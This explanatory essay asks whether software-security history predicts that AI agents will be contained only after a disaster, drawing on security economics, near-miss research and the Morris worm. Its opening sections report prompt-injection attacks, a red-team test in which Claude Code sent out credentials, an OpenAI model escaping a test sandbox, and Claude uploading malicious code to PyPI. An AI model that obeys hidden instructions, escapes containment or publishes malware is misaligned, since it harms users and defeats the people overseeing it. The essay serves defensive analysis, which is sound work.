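# Does the history of software security predict that AI agents will be contained only after a disaster?

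## What it means for containment to wait for a disaster

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a browser or an email account, over many steps. Containment means technical limits on what an agent or program can reach and change, regardless of what it tries to do. Software makers have often put such limits on ordinary programs only after an attack, and the same could happen with agents. In January 2026 the software developer and blogger Simon Willison predicted in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (2026) that the industry would solve sandboxing, the isolation of untrusted code, within a year. He also predicted that coding agents, which write and run software for their users, were due a "Challenger disaster" in the same year, a reference to the US space shuttle that broke apart in 1986 and killed its crew of seven.

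Willison was hopeful about sandboxing because the technical parts already existed, companies could make money by combining them, and the remaining work was to make them easy to use. He expected a disaster because so many people, himself included, let coding agents run with almost unlimited powers over their machines and were reassured by each run that did no damage. The security researcher Johann Rehberger calls this habit the normalization of deviance. The worst case Willison could picture was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Hidden instructions would take over one programmer's agent, which would then add them to the software packages that the programmer publishes. He also admitted that he had predicted a headline-grabbing attack of this kind every six months and that none had happened.

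By late September neither forecast had clearly come true. Willison (2026) told a developers' conference in San Jose that about 40 of its 277 sessions touched on sandboxing or agent security, citing this as evidence of effort. He thought the disaster he had in mind, in which hijacked coding agents cause real economic damage, had not really happened so far that year. Earlier that month, Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quoted a tester's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, cannot hold a modern agent with hacking skills.

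Neither forecast depends on the other. Commercial demand could produce good sandboxes before any hijacked agent does serious damage, or the damage could come first and create the demand. Judging from the history of software security which order is more likely requires a clearer idea of what containment does and how bad an event must be to count as a disaster.

### An agent that reads email

An AI agent might be able to read its owner's email and run commands on the owner's computer. The owner asks it to collect the month's invoices into a spreadsheet. It opens the mailbox, saves the attachments, writes a short program to extract the totals, runs it, gets an error, corrects the program and runs it again. The model chooses each step after receiving the result of the previous one, rather than following steps that someone wrote beforehand.

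Capable agents can choose from a wide range of actions. In June, Willison (2026) described giving Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, a screenshot of a stray scrollbar and a one-line request to find the cause. While he was away from his desk, it opened browser windows, wrote a tool to take screenshots of them, altered the application's templates to simulate a keystroke, and set up a small web server to collect measurements. The fix was two lines long. Willison observed that a coding agent can do anything its user can do by typing commands.

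Now suppose that one of the invoices comes from a stranger and contains a line of white text on a white background, telling the model to find the owner's saved passwords and send them to an outside address. The owner would not see the line, but the model reads it along with the owner's request, cannot reliably tell the two apart, and may act on both. Security researchers call this prompt injection, where an AI model reads instructions hidden in other material and follows them as if its user had given them. Second Thoughts' *We’re In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* describes how researchers used white text to hide instructions in a Reddit comment and got the AI browser Comet to generate a temporary password for a test account and pass it on.

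One defence is supervision, in which the agent asks its owner before each risky step. But according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users of its coding agent Claude Code approved about 93% of permission requests, and paid less attention to each as the requests piled up. Developers can also train the model to recognise hidden instructions, which makes an accident less likely but still possible.

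Containment does not depend on the model's judgement. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which code runs without access to the rest of the system or network. If the email agent works in a sandbox that holds only the invoices and has no internet access, the stranger's instruction fails even when the model obeys it, because the agent can't find any passwords or send them anywhere. A related rule, least privilege, is to give a program or agent only the access its task requires. An agent that collects invoices needs permission to read the mailbox, but not to send from it, delete messages or open the rest of the disk.

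Containment makes an agent less useful. An owner who wants an agent to answer mail has to let it send mail, which opens the channel that a thief would use.

An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows what can happen without these limits. A researcher sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary collaboration, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt asked the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the legitimate user, so the model and the filters around it had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network traffic and on which files the agent could read would have stopped the attack.

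### Four degrees of harm

"Disaster" and "warning shot" can both refer to events of very different sizes. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that shaped policy on other technologies, gives one definition under which a warning shot must be a global catastrophe, and notes that some people use the term for any event that raises concern. A definition between these two is more useful for software, in which a warning shot is an event that shows a larger danger is possible but is not itself that danger. This definition doesn't specify how much harm the event causes, so a four-step scale helps.

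| Step | What has happened | What a lasting reform at this point would show |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration without harm | Someone has shown that an attack or failure is possible, and nobody has lost anything | Reform needs no harm |
| Near miss | A safeguard failed, but the damage was small or quickly repaired | Reform needs little harm |
| Serious incident | Losses were large, but the victims and the wider system recover | Reform needs no disaster |
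| Disaster | People have died, or the losses are society-wide or beyond undoing | Consistent with both "reform waits for harm" and "reform waits for a disaster" |

Researchers regularly demonstrate attacks on AI agents. At the Black Hat security conference, a team presented controlled tests of 14 attacks on assistants built on Google's Gemini model. The attacks used instructions hidden in shared documents, emails and calendar invitations. Second Thoughts reports that they could steal information from an inbox, spy on the victim by connecting the computer to a video call, and turn on the victim's furnace at home.

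Anthropic disclosed a near miss in July 2026. After an OpenAI model broke out of a test sandbox and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents (Willison, 2026). The test prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with a partner, the real set-up had a live connection. In one incident, Claude uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public library of Python packages. Automated scanners removed the package an hour later, but 15 real systems had already run it.

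The Chernobyl virus of the late 1990s was a serious incident. It hid its code in unused gaps inside program files without making them longer, so antivirus software that checked file length missed it. Second Thoughts cites an estimate that it infected sixty million computers. The virus permanently damaged some of them and wiped data from many more, but personal computing continued.

Software has also killed people. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, partly because of programming errors, and several of them died. No attacker was involved, so this was a failure of software safety rather than security. A security failure that clearly belongs on this step is harder to name.

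A single weakness can produce events on any of the four steps. An injected instruction that empties one inbox does limited harm. But according to the cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, such an instruction could spread as a worm if agents can leave instructions for each other in email, Slack or shared documents, because a message that hijacks one agent could use that agent to reach others.

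The claim that reform waits for a disaster is much stronger than the claim that reform waits for harm. A reform that follows a serious incident short of a disaster fits the weaker claim but counts against the stronger one, and a reform that follows a mere demonstration counts against both. Willison's own phrase mixes the two claims. The loss of Challenger killed seven people, but victims could well recover from the event he described in September, in which hijacked agents cause economic damage. The distinction matters in practice because a society that reforms only after disasters loses lives or suffers other losses it cannot reverse, whereas reforming after serious incidents means losing money and data first.

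Outside software, the response has not closely matched the amount of harm. In the AI Impacts list, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did harm too small to measure but still reinforced a tightening of US safety rules. The cloning of Dolly the sheep hurt nobody, yet it appears among the events behind Europe's turn against genetically modified organisms. Covid-19 killed millions, but the hypothesis that it came from a laboratory has not significantly changed policy on virus research. If these cases are any guide, no fixed amount of damage triggers reform, and something besides the damage must explain why only some events lead to it.

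### What counts as reform

A reform is a lasting change, unlike a patch, which repairs a single flaw. A reform is reactive if it is made because harm has occurred, and early if it is made before the harm it guards against. In October 2026, Willison described how a firm called Parameter Labs had found a way to take over ChatGPT accounts through a shared link. OpenAI patched the flaw and paid a $5,000 bounty. Its response would amount to a reform if the company also changed how it isolates untrusted web pages inside ChatGPT, or how much it spends on finding such flaws.

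Those two possibilities are different kinds of change. The first is a change in practice, which is how people build, test and run software. Starting a coding agent in a sandbox by default is another example. The second is a change in funding, which is the money and paid time that go into finding and repairing flaws. Willison was complaining about funding when he said $5,000 was a bit cheap for such a serious vulnerability. A third kind is a change in institutions, which are the organisations and rules that outlast any one product, such as a regulator, an emergency response team or a legal duty to report incidents.

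Practice, funding and institutions can change at different times, so treating them as one thing distorts the history. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had existed for four years and utilities had already cancelled many planned reactors. Developers of AI agents might likewise adopt sandboxes early while legislators wait for a catastrophe, or legislators might act while everyday practice stays loose.

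### Two ways for history to predict

One way to predict from history is to count past cases. Suppose eight in ten large improvements in software security followed an attack. Someone with no particular reason to think AI agents are unusual would then estimate a roughly 80% chance that their containment will also follow an attack.

The figure depends on the list, and such lists tend to overrepresent reforms that followed a disaster. Preventing an attack generates fewer headlines and inquiries than suffering one. The AI Impacts list has this bias by design, because it collects events that campaigners used to press for new policies and so excludes reforms that no event prompted. AI Impacts also warns that, for some entries, it did not read the sources thoroughly or check that they represent the wider literature.

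Counting quiet years, by contrast, can make the danger seem smaller than it is. If the chance of a headline attack were 20% in each half-year, independent of the rest, six half-years in a row would still pass without one about a quarter of the time (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26), so Willison's run of failed forecasts is weak evidence that the danger is slight.

The other way is to find out why defences came late in the past and check whether the same causes affect agents. Second Thoughts does this when it compares agents with Windows 95. Windows 95 let any program do almost anything to any data on the machine, because older programs relied on that freedom and removing it would have broken thousands of them. Microsoft could not repair the design. It built a separate system, Windows NT, and spent years moving users to it. Agents attract customers in a similar way, because broad access lets them take on almost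 any task. If broad access sells agents, developers will be slow to withdraw it, and we can predict this without counting past cases.

An argument from causes fails if the cause is missing or something new interferes, so the differences between the cases matter as much as the similarities. Second Thoughts points out that secure operating systems were already a mature science in 1995 and the work was in migration, whereas nobody knows, even in principle, how to make an AI model secure by design. This difference matters more for securing the model than for containing it. A sandbox keeps the passwords away from the email agent using methods that predate agents and work even if the model doesn't recognise a trick. But the sandbox's walls must hold, and the test that Schneier quoted suggests that ordinary walls are weaker when the program inside can search them for holes.

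When the number of late reforms suggests one prediction and the reasons for their timing suggest another, the reasons deserve more weight. Suppose ten reforms all came late because software developers lacked something that agent developers already have, such as customers willing to pay for isolation. Those ten would be poor evidence about agents, while even a single early reform would be good evidence if it happened in circumstances like those of agent developers.

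## Why defences are put off until something goes wrong

Companies are most willing to pay for protection when they would bear the loss themselves, but in computing the loss often falls on someone else. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as weak technology. He began with a survey of cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless, until epidemics of fraud ended their complacency. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

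Economists call harm to people outside a decision an externality. In early 2000, attackers took over large numbers of computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. According to Anderson, the economist Hal Varian observed that computer owners might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their own machines, but would hardly spend $1 to stop those machines from being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Varian proposed charging the operators of the networks that the flood came from, who could then press their users to install protection or supply it themselves. A hijacked AI agent that passes malicious instructions to other people's agents would create the same problem, since its owner could prevent the harm but would suffer little of it.

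### What buyers cannot see

Even a buyer who would bear the whole loss may not pay for security, because secure and insecure products look alike. Anderson explained this with the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". Suppose 100 good used cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones are worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars come to market. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000, and no good cars are sold even though buyers would have paid $3,000 for one they could recognise.

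Someone choosing software can compare prices and features but can't easily tell how carefully the programmers looked for flaws. A company that pays for careful work has to recover the money from customers who see no difference, while a careless competitor can undercut it.

Whether independent testing helps depends on who hires the tester. Under the Orange Book scheme, the US government evaluated products that it would itself rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, the seller paid a commercial laboratory, and so had a reason to look for the one that asked the fewest questions. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed Common Criteria evaluations and found none satisfactory.

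Sellers also have a reason to hurry. A software product becomes more valuable as more people use it, extra copies cost almost nothing to make, and customers find it expensive to switch to another system. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, so releasing a product early can be worth more than making it secure. Anderson summed up the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and called it perfectly rational in many of these markets.

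To become dominant, a platform also has to attract developers, and strict security makes their work harder. Windows NT had access controls, which Windows 95 lacked, but most applications ran with administrator privileges or needed equally dangerous services, so the controls often made no difference. A company can build containment and still leave its customers exposed if the programs they want won't run inside it.

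### When waiting is cheaper

These incentives explain why companies spend less on security than would be best for society. Even a company that would bear the whole loss may have good reason to delay, because it doesn't know whether the attack will ever come.

Suppose a defence costs 100, and there is a 0.3 probability that the threat it guards against is real. A firm that buys the defence now pays 100 for certain. If it waits, there is a 0.7 probability that nothing happens and it pays nothing. Otherwise it suffers a first attack, which costs it L, and then buys the defence. The expected cost of waiting is

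0.3 × (L + 100),

which is less than 100 whenever L is below about 233. If the first attack would cost the firm 150, waiting costs 75 on average and saves it 25.

Now suppose the attack does 600 of damage, of which the firm bears 150 and its customers and other outsiders bear 450. The firm's expected cost of waiting is still 75, so it waits. For society as a whole, waiting costs 0.3 × (600 + 100) = 210, more than twice the price of the defence. The firm has judged the risk correctly and made a sensible decision for itself, but that decision leaves society 110 worse off on average.

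The result depends on what the defence costs later. If the firm has to rebuild its product after the attack, at a cost of 300 instead of 100, the expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × (150 + 300) = 135, and the firm should buy now. Microsoft faced this problem with Windows 95, because it could add real isolation only by moving its users to a different system. The result also depends on how the firm learns that the threat is real. If a researcher demonstrates the attack before any criminal uses it, L is zero, and the expected cost of waiting is only 0.3 × 100 = 30 for both the firm and society. Waiting is therefore cheaper for a firm that responds to demonstrations than for one that responds only after a loss.

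Financial theorists would say the firm holds a real option, the right to invest later without any obligation to do so. The option is worth more when the future is more uncertain and when the money would be harder to recover. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn applied this idea to security in 2003, and *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) restates their example. A company is considering hiring a security consultant for a year at a non-refundable fee of $1 million. The consultant will prevent losses of either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and the company will know which after one month.

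If the company hires the consultant at once, it expects to save $120,000 a month, or $1.44 million over the year. Subtracting the $1 million fee leaves $440,000. If it waits a month, it hires the consultant only if the losses turn out to be high, in which case it gains 11 × $200,000 − $1 million = $1.2 million. The chance of high losses is 50%, so waiting has an expected value of $600,000. The option to wait is therefore worth the difference, $160,000, even after counting the month of losses the consultant could have prevented.

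Gordon and colleagues then suppose that the company joins a group of firms that share details of their breaches. With this information, it can predict with 85% accuracy whether its own losses will be high. It hires the consultant immediately if it predicts high losses and waits otherwise. Its expected gain rises to $646,000, which is $46,000 more than if it waited regardless of the prediction. If the predictions were less than about 72% accurate, waiting would still be better. Companies can therefore act earlier by learning from attacks on others, but only if the information is good and the victims are similar enough to them.

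The example is hypothetical, but the same project also studied real companies. In interviews, executives gave little or no weight to the losses a breach would cause outsiders. The four breached companies in its case studies increased security spending immediately afterwards. The retailer Target, which discovered a major breach in December 2013, told investors that it would speed up an investment it had already planned, of about $100 million in chip-enabled payment cards and card readers.

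### Many threats and one weakest link

Most organisations face many possible attacks and can't afford to block them all. Böhme and Moore (2010) described a model, first published in 2009, in which a defender faces several routes of attack and an attacker always uses the cheapest one left open, if it is profitable. The defender knows what each defence costs but has only a rough idea of what each attack would cost the attacker. After an attack, the defender can block the route the attacker used, and the attacker then moves on to the next cheapest.

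One model compares a defender who gets only one chance to buy defences with one who can buy more after each attack. In its numerical example, there are 25 threats, and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The uncertainty, σ, measures how far the true cost of an attack may differ from the defender's estimate.

| | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 4 | σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One chance to buy** | | | | |
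| Defences bought | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 31.2% | none | none |
| **Can buy more later** | | | | |
| Defences bought at the start | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

Böhme and Moore compare a defender who can buy defences only once with one who can add more later. With no uncertainty, both block the 11 cheapest attacks, and the rest are unprofitable for the attacker. With a little uncertainty, the defender who can buy later starts with fewer defences and suffers more attacks, but earns a better return by spending less on defences that no attacker tests. When uncertainty is high, the defender with only one chance buys nothing, while the other still blocks the likeliest threats. Being able to add defences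 later can therefore encourage early defence as well as delay it. Böhme and Moore also found that if defences require a large upfront investment, a moderately uncertain defender should buy more of them at the start.

British banks' experience with payment cards fits the pattern. When banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, as expected. But criminals moved faster than the banks had foreseen to foreign cash machines and to purchases where no card was present. Many banks then began giving customers devices to check PINs for online purchases too.

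The model assumes no externalities, so it shows that uncertainty alone can make a company put off defences, even against known threats. But it counts only the defender's own losses, and Böhme and Moore acknowledge that governments may still need to step in if attacks that a company can tolerate do a lot of damage to others.

### How much a reactive defender loses

A company that reacts to attacks will do worse than one that foresaw them all, but the difference can be small. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) puts a limit on the difference in a pessimistic model, where the attacker knows exactly how the defender has spent the security budget and may act irrationally.

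The model represents a computer system as a network of links, where each link is a step an attacker could take, such as moving from a web server to the database behind it. In each round, the defender divides a fixed budget among the links, and the more it spends on a link, the more an attacker must pay to use it. The attacker chooses a path through the network, pays the cost of each link, and collects a reward for each part of the system reached.

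The proactive defender knows the whole network, divides its budget among the links once and never changes the division. The reactive defender knows only the links that attackers have already used, and after each attack it shifts some of its budget towards those links. Before the first attack it knows of no links, so it protects none.

Barth and colleagues proved that the attacker's average profit per round against the reactive defender exceeds the profit against the best fixed defence by at most

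B √(log|E| / 2T) + B (log|E| + c) / T.

Here |E| is the number of links, T is the number of rounds, and c is the average of 1/w over all links. A link's attack surface, w, is larger if the link is harder to defend. For a network of 100 links, each with an attack surface of 1, the limit is about 21% of the budget per round after 100 rounds and about 1.6% after 10,000. The limit per round shrinks towards zero, but the limit on the total extra profit keeps growing, roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

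A second theorem concerns the attacker's return, which is the total reward divided by the total cost. For any α above zero, the return against the reactive defender is eventually at most 1 + α times the return against the best fixed defence. For the same 100 links, with a single way into the network, the return is guaranteed to be at most 10% higher than against the best fixed defence only after about 47,000 rounds. That is the worst case, and a reactive defender may do well much sooner. Still, the guarantee is more reassuring for credit card fraud, which involves thousands of small attacks, than for attacks that are rare and large.

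Reacting can even be better than planning if the planner misjudges what attackers want. Suppose a company has ten equally exposed databases and doesn't know that only one is valuable to attackers. A proactive defender would spread the budget evenly, which gives attackers ten times the return they would get if the defender knew which database was valuable. A reactive defender learns which one it is by seeing which one they attack.

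These results hold only if the defender can move its budget without penalty, for example by reassigning staff from firewalls to databases, and if no single attack is catastrophic. Containment often fails the first condition, because a company that has built its product around broad access can't isolate that product just by reassigning a few engineers. The second condition matters because after a catastrophe, as Barth and colleagues put it, there is no "next round" in which to use what the defender has learned.

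The earlier example shows how much this second condition matters. Suppose the firm is worth 5,000 and the first attack would destroy it. It could not buy the defence afterwards, so the expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × 5,000 = 1,500, against 100 for buying now. Even if the probability of a real threat were only 0.03, the expected cost of waiting would be 150. Waiting can save a firm at most the price of the defence, whereas the loss has no such limit. The same reasoning applies to a society facing deaths or other permanent losses.

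But a company can't lose more than it is worth. If the firm were worth only 150, an attack that destroyed it would cost its owners 150, however much damage it did to others. Waiting would then cost them 0.3 × 150 = 45, so they would still prefer to wait. A small company with dangerous software may therefore have a reason to wait even when the risk of an unrecoverable loss means that society has none.

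In all three models, a defender that can recover will act once it has learned enough from a month of losses or a few attacks. On the scale from demonstrations to disasters, such events usually count as near misses or serious incidents. The models therefore give a reason to expect reactive reform, but not to expect that it must wait for a disaster.

### The case for reacting

Some researchers go further and argue that companies often waste money on security, so reacting is the better policy. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, concluded that a firm should generally spend only a small fraction of the loss it expects from a breach. Katz and Livshits (2016), in *Toward an Evidence-based Design for Reactive Security Policies and Mechanisms*, pointed out that when attackers abandon old methods for more lucrative ones, defenders rarely retire the old defences,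 because they can seldom prove that a defence is no longer useful. The defences accumulate, and each one slows the system down, needs maintenance and raises false alarms. Katz and Livshits proposed defences that can be adjusted according to evidence of which attacks are happening.

Looking for flaws in advance can also be a poor investment. Anderson imagined a large program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for ten million hours will find about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so the attacker's bug will almost certainly not be among them. (Anderson put the defender's chance of finding it at 10%, but his own figures give 1%, which makes his point stronger.)

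The argument for small budgets is weaker than it looks because Gordon and Loeb's model doesn't include an attacker who responds to the defence. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) added one and found that the defender's best investment was in general substantially higher. Both models also calculate the best policy for the defender, which can differ greatly from the best policy for everyone affected.

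The argument about wasted effort applies more to finding and fixing individual flaws than to containment. Anderson suggested that defenders could avoid this problem by making the security-critical part of a system small enough to check thoroughly. A sandbox works similarly, since its designers have to secure its boundary rather than everything inside it. They also have less need to guess which attack will come. But Anderson doubted that software companies would adopt a small secure core soon, because it would make applications harder to develop and the platform less attractive to developers.

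Reacting to attacks therefore makes the most sense when they are frequent, small and easy to detect, and when defences can be changed quickly. Many companies face fraud and nuisance of this kind. The argument for reacting fails for rare attacks that could do permanent damage, because they don't meet its assumptions.

### Near misses that people count as successes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that organisations and managers learn less from near misses than from obvious failures. When luck prevents a failure, people judge the event a success and feel safer. They can therefore fail to act at what should be the ideal time, when the danger has been revealed but has done little harm.

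In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed participants data on how often a failure occurred. One group also read a paragraph about a near miss. This let the researchers separate the risk people could calculate, which was the same for both groups, from the risk they felt.

Tinsley and Dillon showed in a later paper with Matthew Cronin that people's response to a near miss depends on how they interpret it (abstract quoted in Schneier 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and made riskier decisions. Seeing the same event as a disaster that almost happened should make people more careful. Tinsley has since written that organisations sometimes fail to learn from near misses because of poor leadership, but that more basic psychological factors also contribute.

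The misreading can be large enough to change a firm's decision. Suppose a real threat would produce an attack in half of all years. The firm that puts the probability of a real threat at 0.3 should then lower its estimate after a year without an attack to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.7), or about 0.18, which makes waiting more attractive. But if an attacker got in during the year and found nothing worth stealing, the firm should raise its estimate to 1, because it now knows the threat is real. If its managers treat the year as one without an attack because there were no losses, they will lower the estimate to 0.18 instead. They will then put the cost of waiting at about 44 and keep waiting when they should buy the defence.

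If managers make this mistake repeatedly, it can become part of how an organisation works. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the way people come to accept departures from safe practice as normal. Her best-known case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but the shuttles had returned safely, and NASA came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

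Rehberger's blog post *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Embrace The Red, December 2025) applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents. Language models don't reliably follow instructions, especially when an attacker has written some of the text they read. Yet companies increasingly let a model's output trigger actions with real consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they relax their precautions or drop human review, reasoning that "it worked last time". In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, Rehberger warned that organisations mistake the absence of a successful attack for strong security.

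Rehberger argued from analogy, without measurements, but Claude Code's users approve almost every permission request, which gives the argument some support. A good record is also weaker evidence of safety for an agent than it was for the shuttle, because nobody was trying to make the shuttle's seals fail. An attacker can wait until agents have access to something worth stealing, and the agents' record will look excellent until then.

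Willison asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm. If uncertainty were the only problem, a convincing demonstration should be enough to make companies act. But if people count demonstrations and near misses as evidence of safety, companies will act only after a loss that nobody can mistake for a success, and that loss may have to be much larger than the first one they could have learned from.

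## How an incident becomes a reform: the Morris worm of 1988

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon published an explanation of why governments act on some problems and leave others alone for years. From interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy, he concluded that governments act only when policymakers are paying attention to a problem, a workable solution already exists, and policymakers have both a motive and an opportunity to adopt it. Kingdon described these conditions as three streams that mostly flow separately, and he used the term "window of opportunity" for the short period in which they can join.

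Attention can jump from one issue to another overnight, but solutions develop slowly as experts propose, criticise and modify them. People whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs therefore prepare solutions in advance and wait for a suitable problem. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) quotes a description of them as "surfers waiting for the big wave". If Kingdon is right, an incident will mostly lead to measures that somebody had already worked out. If nobody has a solution ready, attention will probably move on before one is developed. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) notes that policymakers must also be willing and able to solve the problem before policy may change dramatically.

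Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that pushes a problem onto the agenda, and for some other things, such as a powerful symbol. Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*, narrowed the term to sudden, harmful events. Under his 1997 definition, as restated in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a focusing event must be sudden and fairly rare, and the public and policymakers must learn of it at almost the same time. It must also harm an identifiable place or group, or reveal that such harm could happen in future, so a near miss can qualify.

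Birkland called such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can predict how much attention one will attract or what will follow. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings attract enormous attention but seldom change policy, partly because rival groups promote many competing accounts of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that a single event rarely opens a policy window, which more often opens as experience of a problem accumulates. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) called his earlier theory "rather mechanistic". He now argues that an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but cannot create a new policy by itself.

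Kingdon's account mainly helps predict what kind of reform will follow an event, and Birkland's helps predict which events will get attention, but neither gives a precise forecast. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, argues that the flexibility of Kingdon's metaphor, often considered its strength, is its weakness. Once a reform has happened, it is easy to find three streams behind it. The Morris worm of November 1988 is a better test than most cases because officials wrote down what they wanted within days of the attack, before anyone knew which proposals would succeed.

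### What people knew beforehand

In 1988 the Internet was a research network that linked more than 500 smaller networks and about 60,000 computers. Nobody managed the whole network. Each university or laboratory was responsible for its own security, according to *Computer Security* (1989), a review by the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The people who ran the computers were often researchers who did the job part-time.

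Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote a worm that could enter these computers in four ways. The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988), a file of memos and minutes from the following weeks, explains each of them:

- **Mail.** The developer of a mail program called sendmail had added a debugging feature that ran certain messages as programs, and had not disabled it before distributing the software.
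- **User lookup.** A program called fingerd, which gave out information about users, did not check the length of what it received. An overlong input could overwrite nearby memory and start a program of the attacker's choosing.
- **Passwords.** The worm tried dictionary words, variations on each user's name and a list of its own.
- **Trust.** Computers on the same local network often accepted each other's users without asking for a password, so one infected machine could open the way to its neighbours.

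Specialists already knew the network was insecure. In an earlier study, researchers had guessed up to 30% of passwords using only the account name and a few variations of it. According to *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*, a university commission rejected the idea that Morris had done a heroic service by exposing weaknesses, and observed that the many security flaws in Unix, the operating system he attacked, were "generally well known". *The Morris Worm*, a retrospective written fifteen years later, adds that most sites had probably seen some kind of unauthorised access before 1988.

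In May 1988, a rumour that a virus was about to strike prompted a great deal of defensive work before it turned out to be a hoax. When the worm struck in November, DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had started the Internet, reused many of its procedures from May. But neither the known flaws nor the false alarm had led anyone to set up an organisation that could respond to an attack on the whole network.

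### Two days in November

Cornell detected the worm at 5 p.m. on Wednesday, 2 November. By 9 p.m. it had reached Stanford University and the RAND research institute in California. By 4 a.m. it had infected about 1,000 computers, and its traffic was clogging the network and slowing its spread. The worm deleted nothing, but many copies often ran on the same machine, leaving little capacity for anything else.

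Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a fix for sendmail early Thursday morning and one for fingerd around midnight. By Friday evening, most sites had removed the worm. Most of the people who stopped it were university experts who already knew each other, and government staff played only a small part.

This informal network worked well for its members and badly for others. Someone at Harvard posted a warning at 3:34 a.m. on Thursday, but it took 26 hours to reach the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Many sites protected themselves by disconnecting, which also cut them off from news of the repairs. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory installed the sendmail repair on one machine and reconnected it, but the worm got in again. Los Alamos National Laboratory had no Unix expert on site and received conflicting instructions, so its staff could not easily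 tell which repair to trust.

Nobody counted the computers the worm infected. GAO reported that the figure in most accounts, about 6,000, apparently came from someone taking an estimate that MIT had lost 10% of its machines and applying that rate to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the total at 1,000 to 3,000, and the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. Two large government sites estimated their own losses at $72,500 and $100,000, mostly in staff time.

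### From post-mortem to response team

On 8 November, six days after the attack, the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, held a post-mortem. More than 75 researchers and administrators attended, and they unanimously recommended a central place to report problems and obtain repairs, a team of experts ready to respond, and an emergency channel that would still work if the network failed. They also advised the government to stay on good terms with the "old boy network" that had helped it during the attack.

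On the same day, two DARPA officials proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team". It would coordinate the response to attacks, check rumours of new viruses, and give people a place to discuss prevention. Most of its members would be leading programmers from universities, companies and government, on call for emergencies.

DARPA soon created such a body under another name, the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). GAO dated its founding to mid-November, and DARPA (1988) announced it in a press release on 13 December, less than six weeks after the worm. Its coordination centre was at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, in a software institute that DARPA already sponsored. According to *Trusting Infrastructure*, a history of incident response (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), CERT began modestly, with a "handshake agreement" between DARPA and the institute. By the end of the first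 week, the manager had found four people to work on it part-time. One of the first staff to answer the phones was an electrical engineer who passed technical questions to colleagues. The manager's administrative assistant heard about this, decided that she could do the job too, and later became a leader in helping other teams get started.

Kingdon's three conditions fit these events fairly well. The worm got officials' attention, the experts agreed on a solution, and DARPA had a motive to act and could do so without a new law, the consent of software companies or much money. But Kingdon expected solutions to mature slowly before a crisis, and this one seems to have been mostly new. DARPA's officials had learned from the May hoax that someone needed to check rumours, and they had just seen an informal team respond to the worm. They could write the proposal in six days because it mainly gave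 that team an office, a telephone number and official backing.

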